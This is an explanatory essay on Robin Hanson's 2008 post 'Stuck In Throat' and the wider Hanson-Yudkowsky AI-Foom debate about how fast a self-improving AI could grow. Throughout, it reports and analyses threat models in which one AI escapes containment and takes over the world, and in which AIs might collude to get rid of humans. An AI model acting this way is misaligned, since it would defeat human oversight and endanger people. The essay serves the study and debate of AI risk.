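# Robin Hanson's "Stuck In Throat" and the claims about AI takeoff he could not accept

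## What the post says and where it falls in the 2008 debate

*Stuck In Throat* is a post that the economist Robin Hanson published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 30 November 2008. In four paragraphs, Hanson summarizes what he took Eliezer Yudkowsky to believe about AI and then gives his verdict. The belief is that one AI could go from well below human ability to well above it within days, and could then take over the world before anyone had time to respond.

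Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had trained in physics and philosophy and worked for nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on how to build an AI whose goals would be good for people. Both wrote for Overcoming Bias, which LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* describes as a group blog on the mistakes humans make and how to correct them. Yudkowsky posted there daily from August 2007 to May 2009, when the community blog Less Wrong split off from it.

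Hanson and Yudkowsky first discussed AI takeoff in June 2008, then returned to it in November and continued through December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and the comments they left under them. *Stuck In Throat* is chapter 29 of 62.

In *Setting the Stage*, posted on 18 November, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. He thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

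### The vocabulary

"Foom" is the debaters' word for a sudden, very fast rise in an AI's ability, from below human level to far above it. The proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the design of its own mind, which makes it better at the next improvement. A takeoff is local if the growth concentrates in one AI or project and leaves the rest of the world behind, and global if fast growth spreads over many AIs, firms and people who trade with and copy from each other. Yudkowsky introduced the contrast on 16 November, when he complained in a comment that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a better title for Hanson's post that day, *Friendliness Factors*.

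Three measures of time matter. Doubling time is how long a growing quantity, such as output or ability, takes to double. Lead time is how far ahead one team is of the next. Reaction time is how long rivals, governments or the AI's own makers need to notice a change and respond.

Hanson uses "architecture" to mean an AI's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean everything small and modular, such as particular items of knowledge and skill. A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain that thinks as the person did. "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are known and have been chosen to be good for people, which requires more than a lack of hostility.

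The phrase "small team" does not appear in *Stuck In Throat*. It comes from *Friendly Teams*, a post of 15 November in which Hanson mentions the worry that "a small team of AI minds, or even a single mind" might rapidly improve itself and take over. He asks why anyone should believe this of AIs and not of UberTool, an imaginary firm that keeps using its tools to make better tools. *Stuck In Throat* does not use the words "local" or "singleton" either, though the idea of one AI outpacing everyone else recurs throughout it.

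### Hanson's second try at a summary

Hanson opens the post by offering to "try again". His earlier attempt was *AI Go Foom*, which Hanson and Yudkowsky date to 10 November, although it quotes the post of the 18th. That version was nearly all about growth rates. In it, a machine can rewrite its own code and redesign its hardware, so it should improve itself faster than a human brain can. Whatever grows faster wins in the end, however far behind it starts. With a big enough advantage, a single computer could go in a few days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

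Yudkowsky did not endorse this. In a comment he called rushed, he said his thesis was about feedback. He argued that if you fit any reasonable curve to the history of optimization so far, then suppose that an AI uses much of its output of ideas to improve its own efficiency, the resulting curve either stays flat or goes foom, depending on whether the AI is above some threshold.

The summary in *Stuck In Throat* allows for that threshold. It also covers the AI's goals and what people should do about them, which the earlier version left out.

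The first claim Hanson reports is about speed. On this view, people will probably get a human-level AI sometime in the next few decades, from a stupid AI that makes itself smarter. The process is slow and quiet for a long while and then very fast, and the AI is likely to go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week. The world may not notice the AI while it is stupid, and once it is smart it can take over without warning. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, so Hanson seems to have reported him fairly on this point.

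Hanson next summarizes why Yudkowsky thinks an AI could so outpace the society around it, which is that an AI can change its basic mental architecture and humans cannot. How long a given AI needs to foom depends crucially on the architecture it starts with. Current architectures are so bad that an AI built on them would take an eternity, which in effect puts it on the flat side of Yudkowsky's threshold. On this view, success will come from hard, mathematical thinking, of the kind that produced Bayes nets (a way of reasoning with probabilities over a network of causes), because it yields deep insights that lead to much better architectures.

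The containment claim is that an AI much smarter than humans is basically impossible to contain or control, so if it wants the world, it will take it and then achieve whatever ends it has. It is also that nobody should feel confident of knowing those ends from how the AI behaved when it was much less capable than a human, and that without a careful proof of what it wants, its makers have no idea.

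The summary ends with the advice that, in such a situation, if one cannot prevent everyone else from attempting AI, the only reasonable strategy is to try to be first with a Friendly one.

### What Hanson could and could not swallow

Hanson accepts the advice, writing "I don't disagree with this last paragraph", but he says he has trouble with the ones before it. He concedes less than he seems to, because the advice applies only "in such a situation", meaning one where the claims about speed, architecture and containment are true, and only if there is no way to stop other people's attempts. Someone who thought neither condition held could still agree that, if both did, one should try to get there first.

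Hanson finds the speed hardest to believe. He gives "doubling in an hour" as an example of the growth rate Yudkowsky needs, and calls it far out of proportion to earlier growth rates, to what past trends would suggest, and to the views of most AI researchers he had talked to. Hanson also expected fast change. His own reading of economic history, which Yudkowsky had quoted back at him on 18 November, was that the next great transition would bring a doubling time of a week to a month.

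Why should an hour be so different from a week? Hanson's answer is one sentence long: the key issues come from this timescale being so much shorter than teams' lead times and reaction times. Some arithmetic shows what he was getting at. Suppose two projects climb the same exponential curve and one is a day ahead. If ability doubles every month, the leader is about 2% more capable than its rival. If it doubles every week, the edge is about 10%. If it doubles every hour, the leader has had 24 extra doublings, and is ahead by a factor of nearly 17 million. Reaction time works the same way. A government that needs a month to notice and act would have missed a single doubling at the slow end of Hanson's own forecast, and some 720 at the speed he attributes to Yudkowsky. (No real process would go on doubling for that long, but then the government would be too late well before the end.)

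The same calculation only partly supports Hanson. If the leader has a head start of three months instead of a day, even weekly doubling puts it several thousand times ahead, provided the rival cannot copy or buy anything along the way. So a slower takeoff is not enough to stop one project from getting far ahead. Leads must also be short, or secrets must leak, and *Stuck In Throat* gives no argument for either.

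Hanson calls the speed "the key point on which I await Eliezer's more detailed arguments". The 2013 book prints no comment from Yudkowsky or Hanson under this post. Yudkowsky made his detailed case in his own posts between 1 and 3 December.

Hanson's doubt about architecture follows from his doubt about speed. He grants that architectures can influence growth rates, so because he finds hourly doubling incredible, he "must also" have trouble believing that humans will soon find an architecture good enough to produce it. The post gives no separate evidence for the doubt about architecture, so a persuasive argument from Yudkowsky about speed would have removed both. By 2011 Hanson had put the architectural question first. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* he calls it quite unlikely that one AI team could find an architectural innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to ruling the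 world within a few weeks.

The post closes with three more doubts, each a single question.

- Does one "smarts" parameter really capture most of what diverse AIs can do? This goes to the speed claim, which has an AI moving from "much stupider" to "much smarter" as if along a single scale. If ability is really a bundle of separate skills, an AI might be far ahead of people at programming and well behind them at persuasion or at running a factory, and no particular week would count as the one in which it passed them. The containment claim suffers too, since "much smarter than human" is the condition that is supposed to make control impossible.

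- Could an AI's creators see what it wants by slowing its growth as it approaches human level? Here the target is the second half of the containment claim. The summary warns against judging an AI's goals from its behavior while it is *much less* than human, and Hanson asks about watching it when it is nearly human, a case the warning does not cover. The sentence about proof does seem to cover it: if only a proof can tell the makers what the AI wants, then watching it will not do at any level. Hanson's question amounts to asking why the standard should be that high. It also assumes that the makers have a brake and the time to use it, which brings the speed back in.

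- Might faster brain emulations find it easier to track and manage a foom? This one bears on reaction time. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a biological brain would experience an hour as about six weeks, so a takeoff too quick for people to follow might be slow enough for emulated people. It helps only if emulations arrive before self-improving AI does. Hanson expected that they would, probably in two to six decades, while Yudkowsky thought that hand-coded AI was likelier to come first.

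Hanson has "trouble swallowing" everything in the summary before the advice, but he doesn't answer several parts of it. He doesn't say why an AI could not stay unnoticed while stupid, what is wrong with expecting progress to come from mathematical insight, or why an AI much smarter than humans might be containable (his question about emulations comes nearest to addressing containment). He doesn't discuss timing here either, but twelve days earlier, in *Setting the Stage*, he had explained his view by citing the slow progress of direct coding so far and the opinion of most veteran AI researchers that success was many decades away.

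### Total war, singletons and the coalition

The day before *Stuck In Throat*, Hanson published *Total Tech Wars*. It responded to Yudkowsky and to Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, who had both described futures in which the first to get some technology could shut everyone else out. In Yudkowsky's version, a lead of one day was enough. Hanson replied that people can frame any new technology as a war, because some gain more from it than others. If each side believes the other is bent on total victory, both will refuse to share or to tolerate dissent at home, and the belief will become true. He asked what made this technology different from other big ones, and he asked people not to bring about a war by talking as if they were in one.

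Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he would never have used such a combative phrase. His term was "winner take all", which he meant as a description of the terrain. On smooth terrain, nobody ends up with everything even if nobody shares. On steep ground, a participant who hoards will pull away through compound growth, but sharing prevents this. There may also be cliffs, where everyone can share everything up to a given date and the next discovery still gives one participant the option of taking over. He argued that fear of war can be self-fulfilling only on steep ground. He placed nanotechnology on steep ground and AI among the cliffs.

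This was a good answer to the charge of self-fulfilling prophecy, but it depended on the claim that AI has a cliff in it. In the terms of *Stuck In Throat*, a cliff is growth so fast that a small lead turns into total dominance before anyone can react. Hanson replied at once that to show a technology is far more winner-take-all than any humans have ever seen, "you need a damn good additional argument", and that he was still waiting to hear it. *Stuck In Throat*, posted a day later, identifies the claim that this argument has to support.

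Yudkowsky's full reply, *Singletons Rule OK*, also appeared on 30 November, and LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists it just before *Stuck In Throat*. "Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making entity at the highest level. A superintelligent AI that kept advanced nanotechnology to itself would be one, and so would a federal world government with its own army. Yudkowsky now defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to leave some local entity with the *option* of becoming a singleton. What the entity does with that option depends on its goals. An AI indifferent to people would seize everything if it valued that outcome at, say, 1,000 and trading with them at 10, while a Friendly one might never harm or even bother anybody. Yudkowsky was appalled by the future without a singleton, because he expected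 rival powers to waste the universe on grabbing and defending resources.

Yudkowsky also asked Hanson for a "line of retreat", a plan for what he would do if the winner-take-all scenario proved true. The idea is that people can weigh the evidence for a conclusion more easily if they can picture living with it. Hanson first answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight. Yudkowsky said that this was not much of a retreat, and that he would have expected Hanson to look for ways to avoid the war.

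Hanson then said that announcing you are building an AI that will take over the world still sounded to him like a declaration of total war on everyone else. But he allowed that a builder might reasonably feel forced into it by rival projects, and might gather as wide a coalition as possible. "I might well join your coalition, given these assumptions," he wrote, adding that he had tried to make this clear in *Stuck In Throat*. So he meant his agreement with the summary's last paragraph practically, as something he might act on if the premises held.

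Yudkowsky still objected to the word "war". He said that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket, and that his project had not yet stabbed anyone. Hanson replied that a human who steps on an ant may not think of it as war, but he is in for "a world of hurt" if he announces the plan and has badly underestimated how the ant can retaliate. He argued that if new AIs cannot in fact easily take over the world, projects that declare they will do so could start a serious conflict and gain nothing.

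## Why Hanson doubted that one AI could outgrow the world

Hanson had worked on economic history for ten years when he called hourly doubling out of proportion to past growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to two million years of estimated world output. Nobody recorded output for nearly all of that time, so he relied mainly on estimates that the economic historian Brad DeLong had inferred from population figures. A curve of continuously accelerating growth missed the estimates by 10% on average and had output reaching infinity in 2004. A curve with three long periods of steady exponential growth, and a jump in the growth rate between periods, missed by only 1.7%.

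Hanson gave a simpler version in June 2008, five months before the debate, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

| Era | Economy doubled about every | Speedup over the era before | Doublings in the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold | 10 by 2008 |

If another jump of the same kind came, Hanson wrote, the economy would soon take only a week to a month to double. That is faster than the table implies, since 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. His range better fits the older paper, where he estimated that industry was still speeding up toward a doubling time of 6.3 years, and that the next era's would be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which past jump it resembled. In *Wrapping Up*, his post of 7 December 2008, he gave a looser range: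 a worldwide growth rate two or three orders of magnitude faster, after a transition of several years, sometime in the next century. Starting from 15 years, that means doubling every 5.5 to 55 days.

Hanson knew that two jumps were not many to extrapolate from. He thought there might have been earlier ones, when animal brains first appeared and perhaps before, but called the evidence for them very speculative. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series did not continue, he put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. So he treated the record as a starting point, and thought that anyone who wanted to move far from it needed a strong argument.

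Hanson also had a reason for expecting the jump to be worldwide. In a device with thousands of parts, a spectacular gain in one part usually improves the whole only a little, and the world economy has more parts than anything else people have made. He estimated in IEEE Spectrum that even radical nanotechnology would only lower the cost of the capital used in manufacturing, which came to less than 10% of US output. But wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could do most mental work as well as people would be enough to start the next era. They would not have to improve themselves or be smarter than the people they replaced. Firms could make new workers quickly, the cost of those workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing, and a richer economy would spend more on better computers. Everyone who built, owned or hired the machines would share in that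 growth.

### What speed does to a lead

A hypothetical AI project with a millionth of the world's productive capacity would need about 20 doublings to match everyone else combined. If it doubled every hour, about 130,000 times today's growth rate, it would get there in 20 hours, before a rival one day behind had started. If it doubled once a year, it would need 20 years, and a three-month lead would make it only about 19% bigger than its rival.

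Hanson's own forecast falls between these, and there the result depends on whether the project alone speeds up or the whole economy does. A project that doubled every 5.5 days while the rest of the world kept to its present pace would catch up in under four months. But if the whole economy doubles every 5.5 days, a project that only keeps pace stays at a millionth of its size. To take over, the project has to outgrow the world by a huge margin for 20 doublings without anyone copying it, buying it or stopping it. Hourly doubling would make that easy, because nobody would have time to respond. Hanson's objection to the speed was therefore also an objection to takeover by one project, and he needed separate reasons to think that no project would outgrow the rest at slower speeds.

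### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had begun to give his reasons before *Stuck In Throat*. On 12 November, in *Fund UberTool?*, he asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists, and to say what would convince them that a company called UberTool had even a tiny chance of carrying out its plan. UberTool has found a set of tools that improve one another in a loop, with tool A helping to improve B, B helping to improve C, and so on back to A. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson granted that such loops are real and contribute to growth, but he said that they usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had been strong enough to change the world's growth rate substantially.

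The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for thinking, including better tools for building tools. He then led a skilled team that did this for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if a small group with a head start on a powerful general technology could ever pull far ahead of everyone else, this one should have had a decent chance. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

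Hanson doubted that Engelbart had failed because he lacked a few key ideas. He didn't think traveling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools.

Yudkowsky replied on 26 November, in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, that the loop had been too weak. He borrowed a measure from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a chain reaction releases. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out. Engelbart could make it easier to cut and paste text, but he could not improve the parts of the brain that come up with good sentences and arguments. If those parts do nine-tenths of the work, an expected gain of 20% shrinks to 2%. The team also got most of its progress from outside. A group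 that produces 1% of the advances it uses, and becomes 50% better at producing them, speeds up its overall progress by half a percent. Yudkowsky wrote that the result would be different if the tool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the intellectual work that the outside world was doing.

This accounts for Engelbart without giving up foom, but it concedes a good deal, because Yudkowsky agreed that a project that depends on the rest of the world cannot pull far ahead of it. He and Hanson now disagreed about how much an AI could do for itself. Engelbart's history cannot settle that, since his tools never did any of the thinking.

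### Trade and leaks

Hanson thought that people who write about the future habitually overestimate self-sufficiency. *Dreams of Autarky*, a 1999 essay he reposted on 27 November, collects examples: space colonies that import almost nothing, desktop factories that make anything from raw atoms, and a small group whose sudden advance lets it take over everything. For such a takeover to happen, progress in the group's field must depend only on advances in that field, the group must be able to produce those advances at will, and the advances alone must be enough to overpower everyone else. Hanson saw instead a modern economy in which advances in each place depend on advances in all the others. He agreed that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but small groups that traded were too, and they remained far ahead.

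In the comments Hanson added that even highly automated production need not happen in one place, because each group might automate a different part and ship the results to the others. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer could very easily send hard calculations to distant specialized machines, yet it does nearly all of them on its own general-purpose chips. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing were probably both well adapted to present conditions, and he questioned whether anyone knew which way future conditions would push them. Neither had much evidence about which pattern AI would follow. Still, Hanson's point about trade is a problem for the scenario in which one AI outgrows the world, because an AI that cuts itself off to keep its secrets also gives up what it could have bought from others.

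Hanson's other concern was secrecy. *Friendliness Factors* lists fifteen things that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when past wins make the next win easier. They shrink when competitors need each other's products, work to common standards, or can find out what the others are doing. He thought leaks explained why the largest leads came early in history. The first living things left no trace of any rival form of life, and humans left other animals far behind because apes could not copy human inventions. Farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads because they could copy each other.

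Hanson applied this to brain emulations, the kind of machine intelligence he expected first. The leading firm might make many trillions more than its competitors, and the leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. He could not see how either would get far enough ahead to take over, unless there was already a strong world government or a powerful cartel. Carl Shulman objected that firms and armies quite often keep technical secrets for months. Hanson replied that he had never denied this and had claimed only that human projects leak far more to each other than humans did to chimpanzees.

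Shulman's point matters more the faster growth is. A project that keeps a secret for three months gains 19% in ability if ability doubles every year, but enough to outgrow the whole world if it doubles every hour. So Hanson's argument from leaks works only if he is at least roughly right about speed.

### Content over architecture

Even if growth is fast but not hourly, and leaks are ordinary, one project might still outgrow the world if it found a design so good that nobody could compete without it. Hanson answered that design probably matters less than Yudkowsky thought.

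The researcher Hanson most liked to cite was Douglas Lenat, who built Eurisko in the 1980s. Yudkowsky had said that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever made. Lenat concluded from it that researchers overrate architecture, and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He then started Cyc, a project to enter millions of pieces of common sense into a computer, mostly by hand, until it knew enough to read and learn for itself. In *I Heart Cyc*, posted the day after *Stuck In Throat*, Hanson argued that anyone who admired Eurisko should take Lenat's conclusion seriously. A foom that depends on architecture is less plausible if architecture is overrated.

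In a scathing response, Yudkowsky suggested replacing every English word in Cyc with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. He argued that a chess program would play as well as before after such a change. Cyc might still count or check some simple logic, but it would lose all connection to the real world because it never had any knowledge of it. Hanson replied that you couldn't hold a conversation either if someone swapped every word you spoke or heard for a random symbol, and that this would be a terrible test of what you know.

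I think most readers would agree that Yudkowsky had the better argument about Cyc, but it leaves much of Hanson's view unrefuted.

Knowledge can matter more than design even if typing in sentences is a bad way to supply it. Growth could also still be explosive if content matters most. In June, Hanson had allowed that Cyc might one day undergo "a rapid knowledge explosion", since the more it knew, the faster it should learn. But the importance of content affects who benefits, because small modular pieces of knowledge are easier to sell, share and copy than a design that shapes a whole system.

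He had also looked for signs that changes in how minds work had driven past jumps in growth. Yudkowsky's theory emphasized innovations that improve the process of improvement, such as sex in evolution, or writing and science among humans. In *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, from June 2008, Hanson objected that few early farmers could write, and that what people wrote did little to help farming. Scientific thinking had appeared many times and in many places without starting an industrial revolution. He credited farming to the slow accumulation of skill with plants and animals, and industry to networks of specialists that only a large, dense economy could support. He concluded that an AI might be fully able to rewrite itself and still lack the wisdom to do it well. Yudkowsky said Hanson had read too much into the theory, and that farming mattered because it multiplied the number of brains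 at work.

Hanson gave his most vivid version of the argument later, in *Is the City-ularity Near?* (February 2010). The land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, largely because of how people had organized the city, and nobody deeply understood that organization. He imagined some geniuses finding a mathematical theory of cities, building a vastly better one, and using the profits to conquer the world. Nobody worries about this, Hanson wrote, because nobody believes in such a theory. Cities work well when people get many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds, whose parts depend on each other so intricately that no one knows enough to redesign them all at once.

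The analogy with cities is weakest on how easily designs can be tested. A programmer can test a thousand versions of a program and keep the best, which a planner cannot do with New York. That would let AI designs improve faster than cities do, though it doesn't show that any one change would bring an enormous gain.

### From speed to locality

On 30 November, Hanson found the speed hardest to believe. In *Wrapping Up*, on 7 December, he still thought Yudkowsky's growth rate was far too high, but wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality." He described a large community of AI developers who have real customers, follow common standards and share content. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, he thought, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly, but it would still be hard to imagine one project "zooming vastly ahead of others".

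The central question was therefore how powerful architecture could be. Hanson imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness and giving the project just enough extra ability to find the next. Together they would multiply its ability by a million, which he said was nowhere near enough. He had seen nothing like this in AI research, only repeated variations on a few old designs, in systems that had far too little content.

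In *What Core Argument?* on 10 December, Hanson wrote that an AI that went from unimportant to ruling the world would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, within about a week. (Sixty doublings is closer to eighteen orders of magnitude, and fitting them into a week takes one every 2.8 hours.) Hanson was measuring capacity by something like economic output. There are roughly 10^10 humans, so he thought an AI that could beat them all must have about 10^10 times the capacity of one person, and it would start out with far less than one person's. Yudkowsky answered that the AI might take years to reach a critical point, then need to grow by two to six orders of magnitude to get to nanotechnology, and by more after that.

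Hanson's use of economic output as the measure may make takeover look harder than it is. Armies have beaten richer opponents, and an AI with a decisive weapon would not need to match the world's output first. But even at the low end of Yudkowsky's range, the AI would have to improve a hundredfold by itself, and Hanson's question about where the insights would come from still applies. Yudkowsky had argued that the many visible flaws in human thinking were a sign that minds could be much better than ours. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

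The move to locality exposed Hanson to another objection. In a comment on *Wrapping Up*, Yudkowsky wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't outgrow each other than that they won't, as a group, outgrow humans. If they did outgrow humans, they might agree among themselves to get rid of people. Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace with each other, and would not want to threaten those institutions by exterminating humans. Nothing in his growth history supports this claim about law and politics.

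### Hanson's later statements

Hanson kept returning to the subject after he debated Yudkowsky in person in 2011. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists later posts including "Foom Debate, Again" (2013), "How Lumpy AI Services?" (2019) and "Foom Update" (2022). The 2019 title refers to a worry from *Friendliness Factors*, which used "lumpy" for designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Hanson also argued on Hanania's podcast that a fast takeoff was highly unlikely to end the world.

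In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later and had other uses for the resources. This fits his view of takeoff, since waiting could be fatal if trouble arrived in a week but does little harm if it arrives gradually and in plain sight.

By 2023 Hanson had broken the foom fear into separate assumptions. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, he wrote that for foom to happen, an AI must find a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method and that works across a very wide range of tasks and over many orders of magnitude. The AI must also turn from a tool into an agent with its own goals, and those goals must change radically as it grows. The conditions on the method restate his 2008 doubts about speed and a single measure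 of "smarts". The conditions on agency and changing goals are more explicit than anything in *Stuck In Throat*, and they let him reject the scenario even if growth turns out to be fast.

Liron Shapira later debated Hanson, hoping to produce the authoritative sequel to the 2008 exchange. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, Shapira says that he can prepare quickly for most opponents because their positions are compact, but that Hanson's was a "reinforced lattice" of claims, and Hanson had a study to support each point he was asked about. The description fits Hanson's 2008 case, in which his arguments about growth history, leaks, trade and content support each other.

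Hanson is now less committed to emulations. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he still expects economic growth to jump from its fifteen-year doubling time and thinks AI is the most likely cause, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations", but perhaps in more alien forms. He expects the transition to take roughly a decade, which he thinks is plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal problems with AIs' goals. A decade may be less time than it sounds, because most of the growth comes at the end, so testers would have years to study the early systems but much less time with the most important ones. In his 2008 example, the economy takes three years from the first clear signs to reach one doubling a year, and then might grow a millionfold in the next two.

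## How Yudkowsky answered

In the three days after Hanson asked for more detailed arguments about speed, Yudkowsky published three long posts on AI takeoff. He introduced the first, *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December), as a follow-up to six of his earlier posts, and each of the others as a continuation of the one before. He didn't present any of them as a reply to Hanson.

Near the start of the first post, on 1 December, Yudkowsky wrote that most people who object to his scenario object to the "fast" part, but that Hanson had objected to the "local" part. This was odd, because Hanson had just called the speed the hardest part to believe. Yudkowsky was probably thinking of Hanson's earlier posts on tools, leaks and trade, which are mostly about whether one project could outgrow the rest. The slip made little difference, since he promised to address both objections and spent most of the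 first two posts on speed.

### A mind that works on itself

Yudkowsky divides the work behind any solved problem into five levels. The object level is the task itself, such as building a bridge. The next level up is knowledge, such as how gravity works, followed by metaknowledge, or discoveries about how to discover things, such as mathematics and science. The cognitive level is the brain's machinery, which people use constantly without seeing how it works. The metacognitive level is whatever built that machinery, which is natural selection for humans and programmers for an AI.

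People don't get better neurons by learning to build better bridges, and an AI doesn't get a better mind by writing a chess program. But suppose its programmers ask it to improve a method of storing and retrieving memories that it also uses itself. If it succeeds, it can take over its programmers' job by installing the new method in itself, and then start its next task with a better memory.

Hanson had complained that hourly doubling was far out of proportion to history. Yudkowsky answered that past growth was a poor guide because "the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not." Hanson replied in the comments that growth had opened up new channels for growth before, so the question was how similar those cases were to an AI that redesigns itself.

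### Flatline or foom

Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of feedback with a bond. An owner who spends the interest has collected $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. The total depends only on time, y = f(t), and in this case it grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest instead, the rate of growth depends on the total so far, dy/dt = f(y). For the bond this is dy/dt = my, so the interest compounds and the total grows exponentially.

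He then applied this to intelligence. Natural selection had exerted roughly constant pressure on brains, which had improved at a steady or slightly accelerating pace. In the last ten thousand years, brains had stayed about the same, while knowledge had grown exponentially or a little faster. If the results were now used to design the brain, he argued, the process "should either flatline or blow up."

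A compiler, which translates programs into machine code, might optimize itself once, run 50% faster and never improve again. Eurisko improved some of its own rules and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would improve explosively if its improvements were large enough to produce further improvements. Anything between these outcomes would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a condition he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

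Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that returns do not diminish much on the way to human intelligence. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Yet humans can build things that he called a thousand times as neat as anything a chimpanzee can build.

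Hanson said that the difference in brain size was "far from sufficient" to show this, and on 10 December he wrote that he had yet to comprehend the argument. He had reason to doubt it, since people had brains like ours for a very long time before they built much. Some of the thousandfold difference therefore comes from accumulated knowledge, which Hanson would have called content. In 2013 Yudkowsky himself reinterpreted the growth of hominid brains as evidence that extra brain size had become more useful for survival and reproduction, presumably because the wiring had improved. He no longer thought it directly measured how much a larger brain increases intelligence.

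The claim about the keyhole is easier to test. Suppose that ability y grows at a rate that depends on some power of itself:

dy/dt = y^a

The exponent a stands for the returns on ability. If ability doubles, the rate of progress rises by 41% when a is 0.5, doubles when a is 1, and quadruples when a is 2. The table shows what happens if y starts at 1 and initially grows by one unit a year.

| Exponent a | Kind of growth | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Years to grow a millionfold |
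|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Polynomial | 61 | 1,998 |
| 0.9 | Polynomial | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 1.1 | Infinite after 10 years | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | Infinite after 1 year | just under 1 | just under 1 |

Every row includes feedback, but ability explodes only in the last two. With an exponent of 0.9, it grows a millionfold in 30 years without flattening out or blowing up. So recursion alone does not rule out smooth growth, and the outcome depends on the returns. Yudkowsky is right that steady exponential growth needs an exponent of exactly 1, but any exponent between 0 and 1 also gives smooth growth, so the exponent does not have to be precise.

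The starting speed matters too. If the same AI began by growing one unit an hour, with an exponent of 0.9 it would grow a millionfold in 30 hours, and it would matter little that the curve was only polynomial. Yudkowsky's argument in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (9 December) was about this kind of speed. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He saw nothing special about that range, so he expected a foom to need either fewer than 10^15 steps or more than 10^19. This guess is reasonable for a process that runs entirely inside a computer, but weaker for an AI that still depends on human programmers and physical experiments, which would tie its progress to human timescales.

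Yudkowsky said in the first post that he didn't think such equations could describe a real AI. In the second, he said that bottlenecks, windfalls and sudden insights would make the curve impossible to predict, so he would "stick to qualitative predictions." That is a fair defense against the table, but it also means that he had no way to show that the returns for a real AI would produce explosive growth.

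He came closest in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (5 December), where he considered computer chips that double in speed every 18 months. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future might only cut the doubling time to 17 months. But if the engineers were emulated people running on their own chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and the whole infinite series would be over in three years. In symbols, s = e^t becomes dy/dt = e^y. Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic", and it assumes that chips would keep improving at the same rate per year the engineers experienced, at least until the chips neared physical limits.

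Hanson thought models like this were too easy to invent. In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* (4 December), he imagined a startup whose founders have studied many models of demand. In nearly all of them, demand grows either very slowly or very fast, so the founders ask for a million dollars on the chance of making billions. Hanson thought investors would be right to refuse, because few million-dollar investments ever return billions, however many models allow for it. Yudkowsky answered that some companies do succeed on that scale, and that many of the diminishing returns in human economies come from bad incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organizations, problems a single mind would not have. Hanson replied that returns also diminish because people pick the easiest improvements first, and that this would apply to a single mind too.

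In *Wrapping Up*, Hanson added that dozens of factors usually grow together, with several loops in which each helps another, and "usually it all adds up to exponential growth". A model with only two factors that speed each other up can reach infinity, but a real foom needs a loop much stronger than all the effects that dampen it. This seems right, and Yudkowsky later took up the same question. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he proposed that each side write down its curves for the return on investment in thinking and say which alternatives it believed history had ruled out. His institute, MIRI, called the subject of the 93-page report an open problem in *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013).

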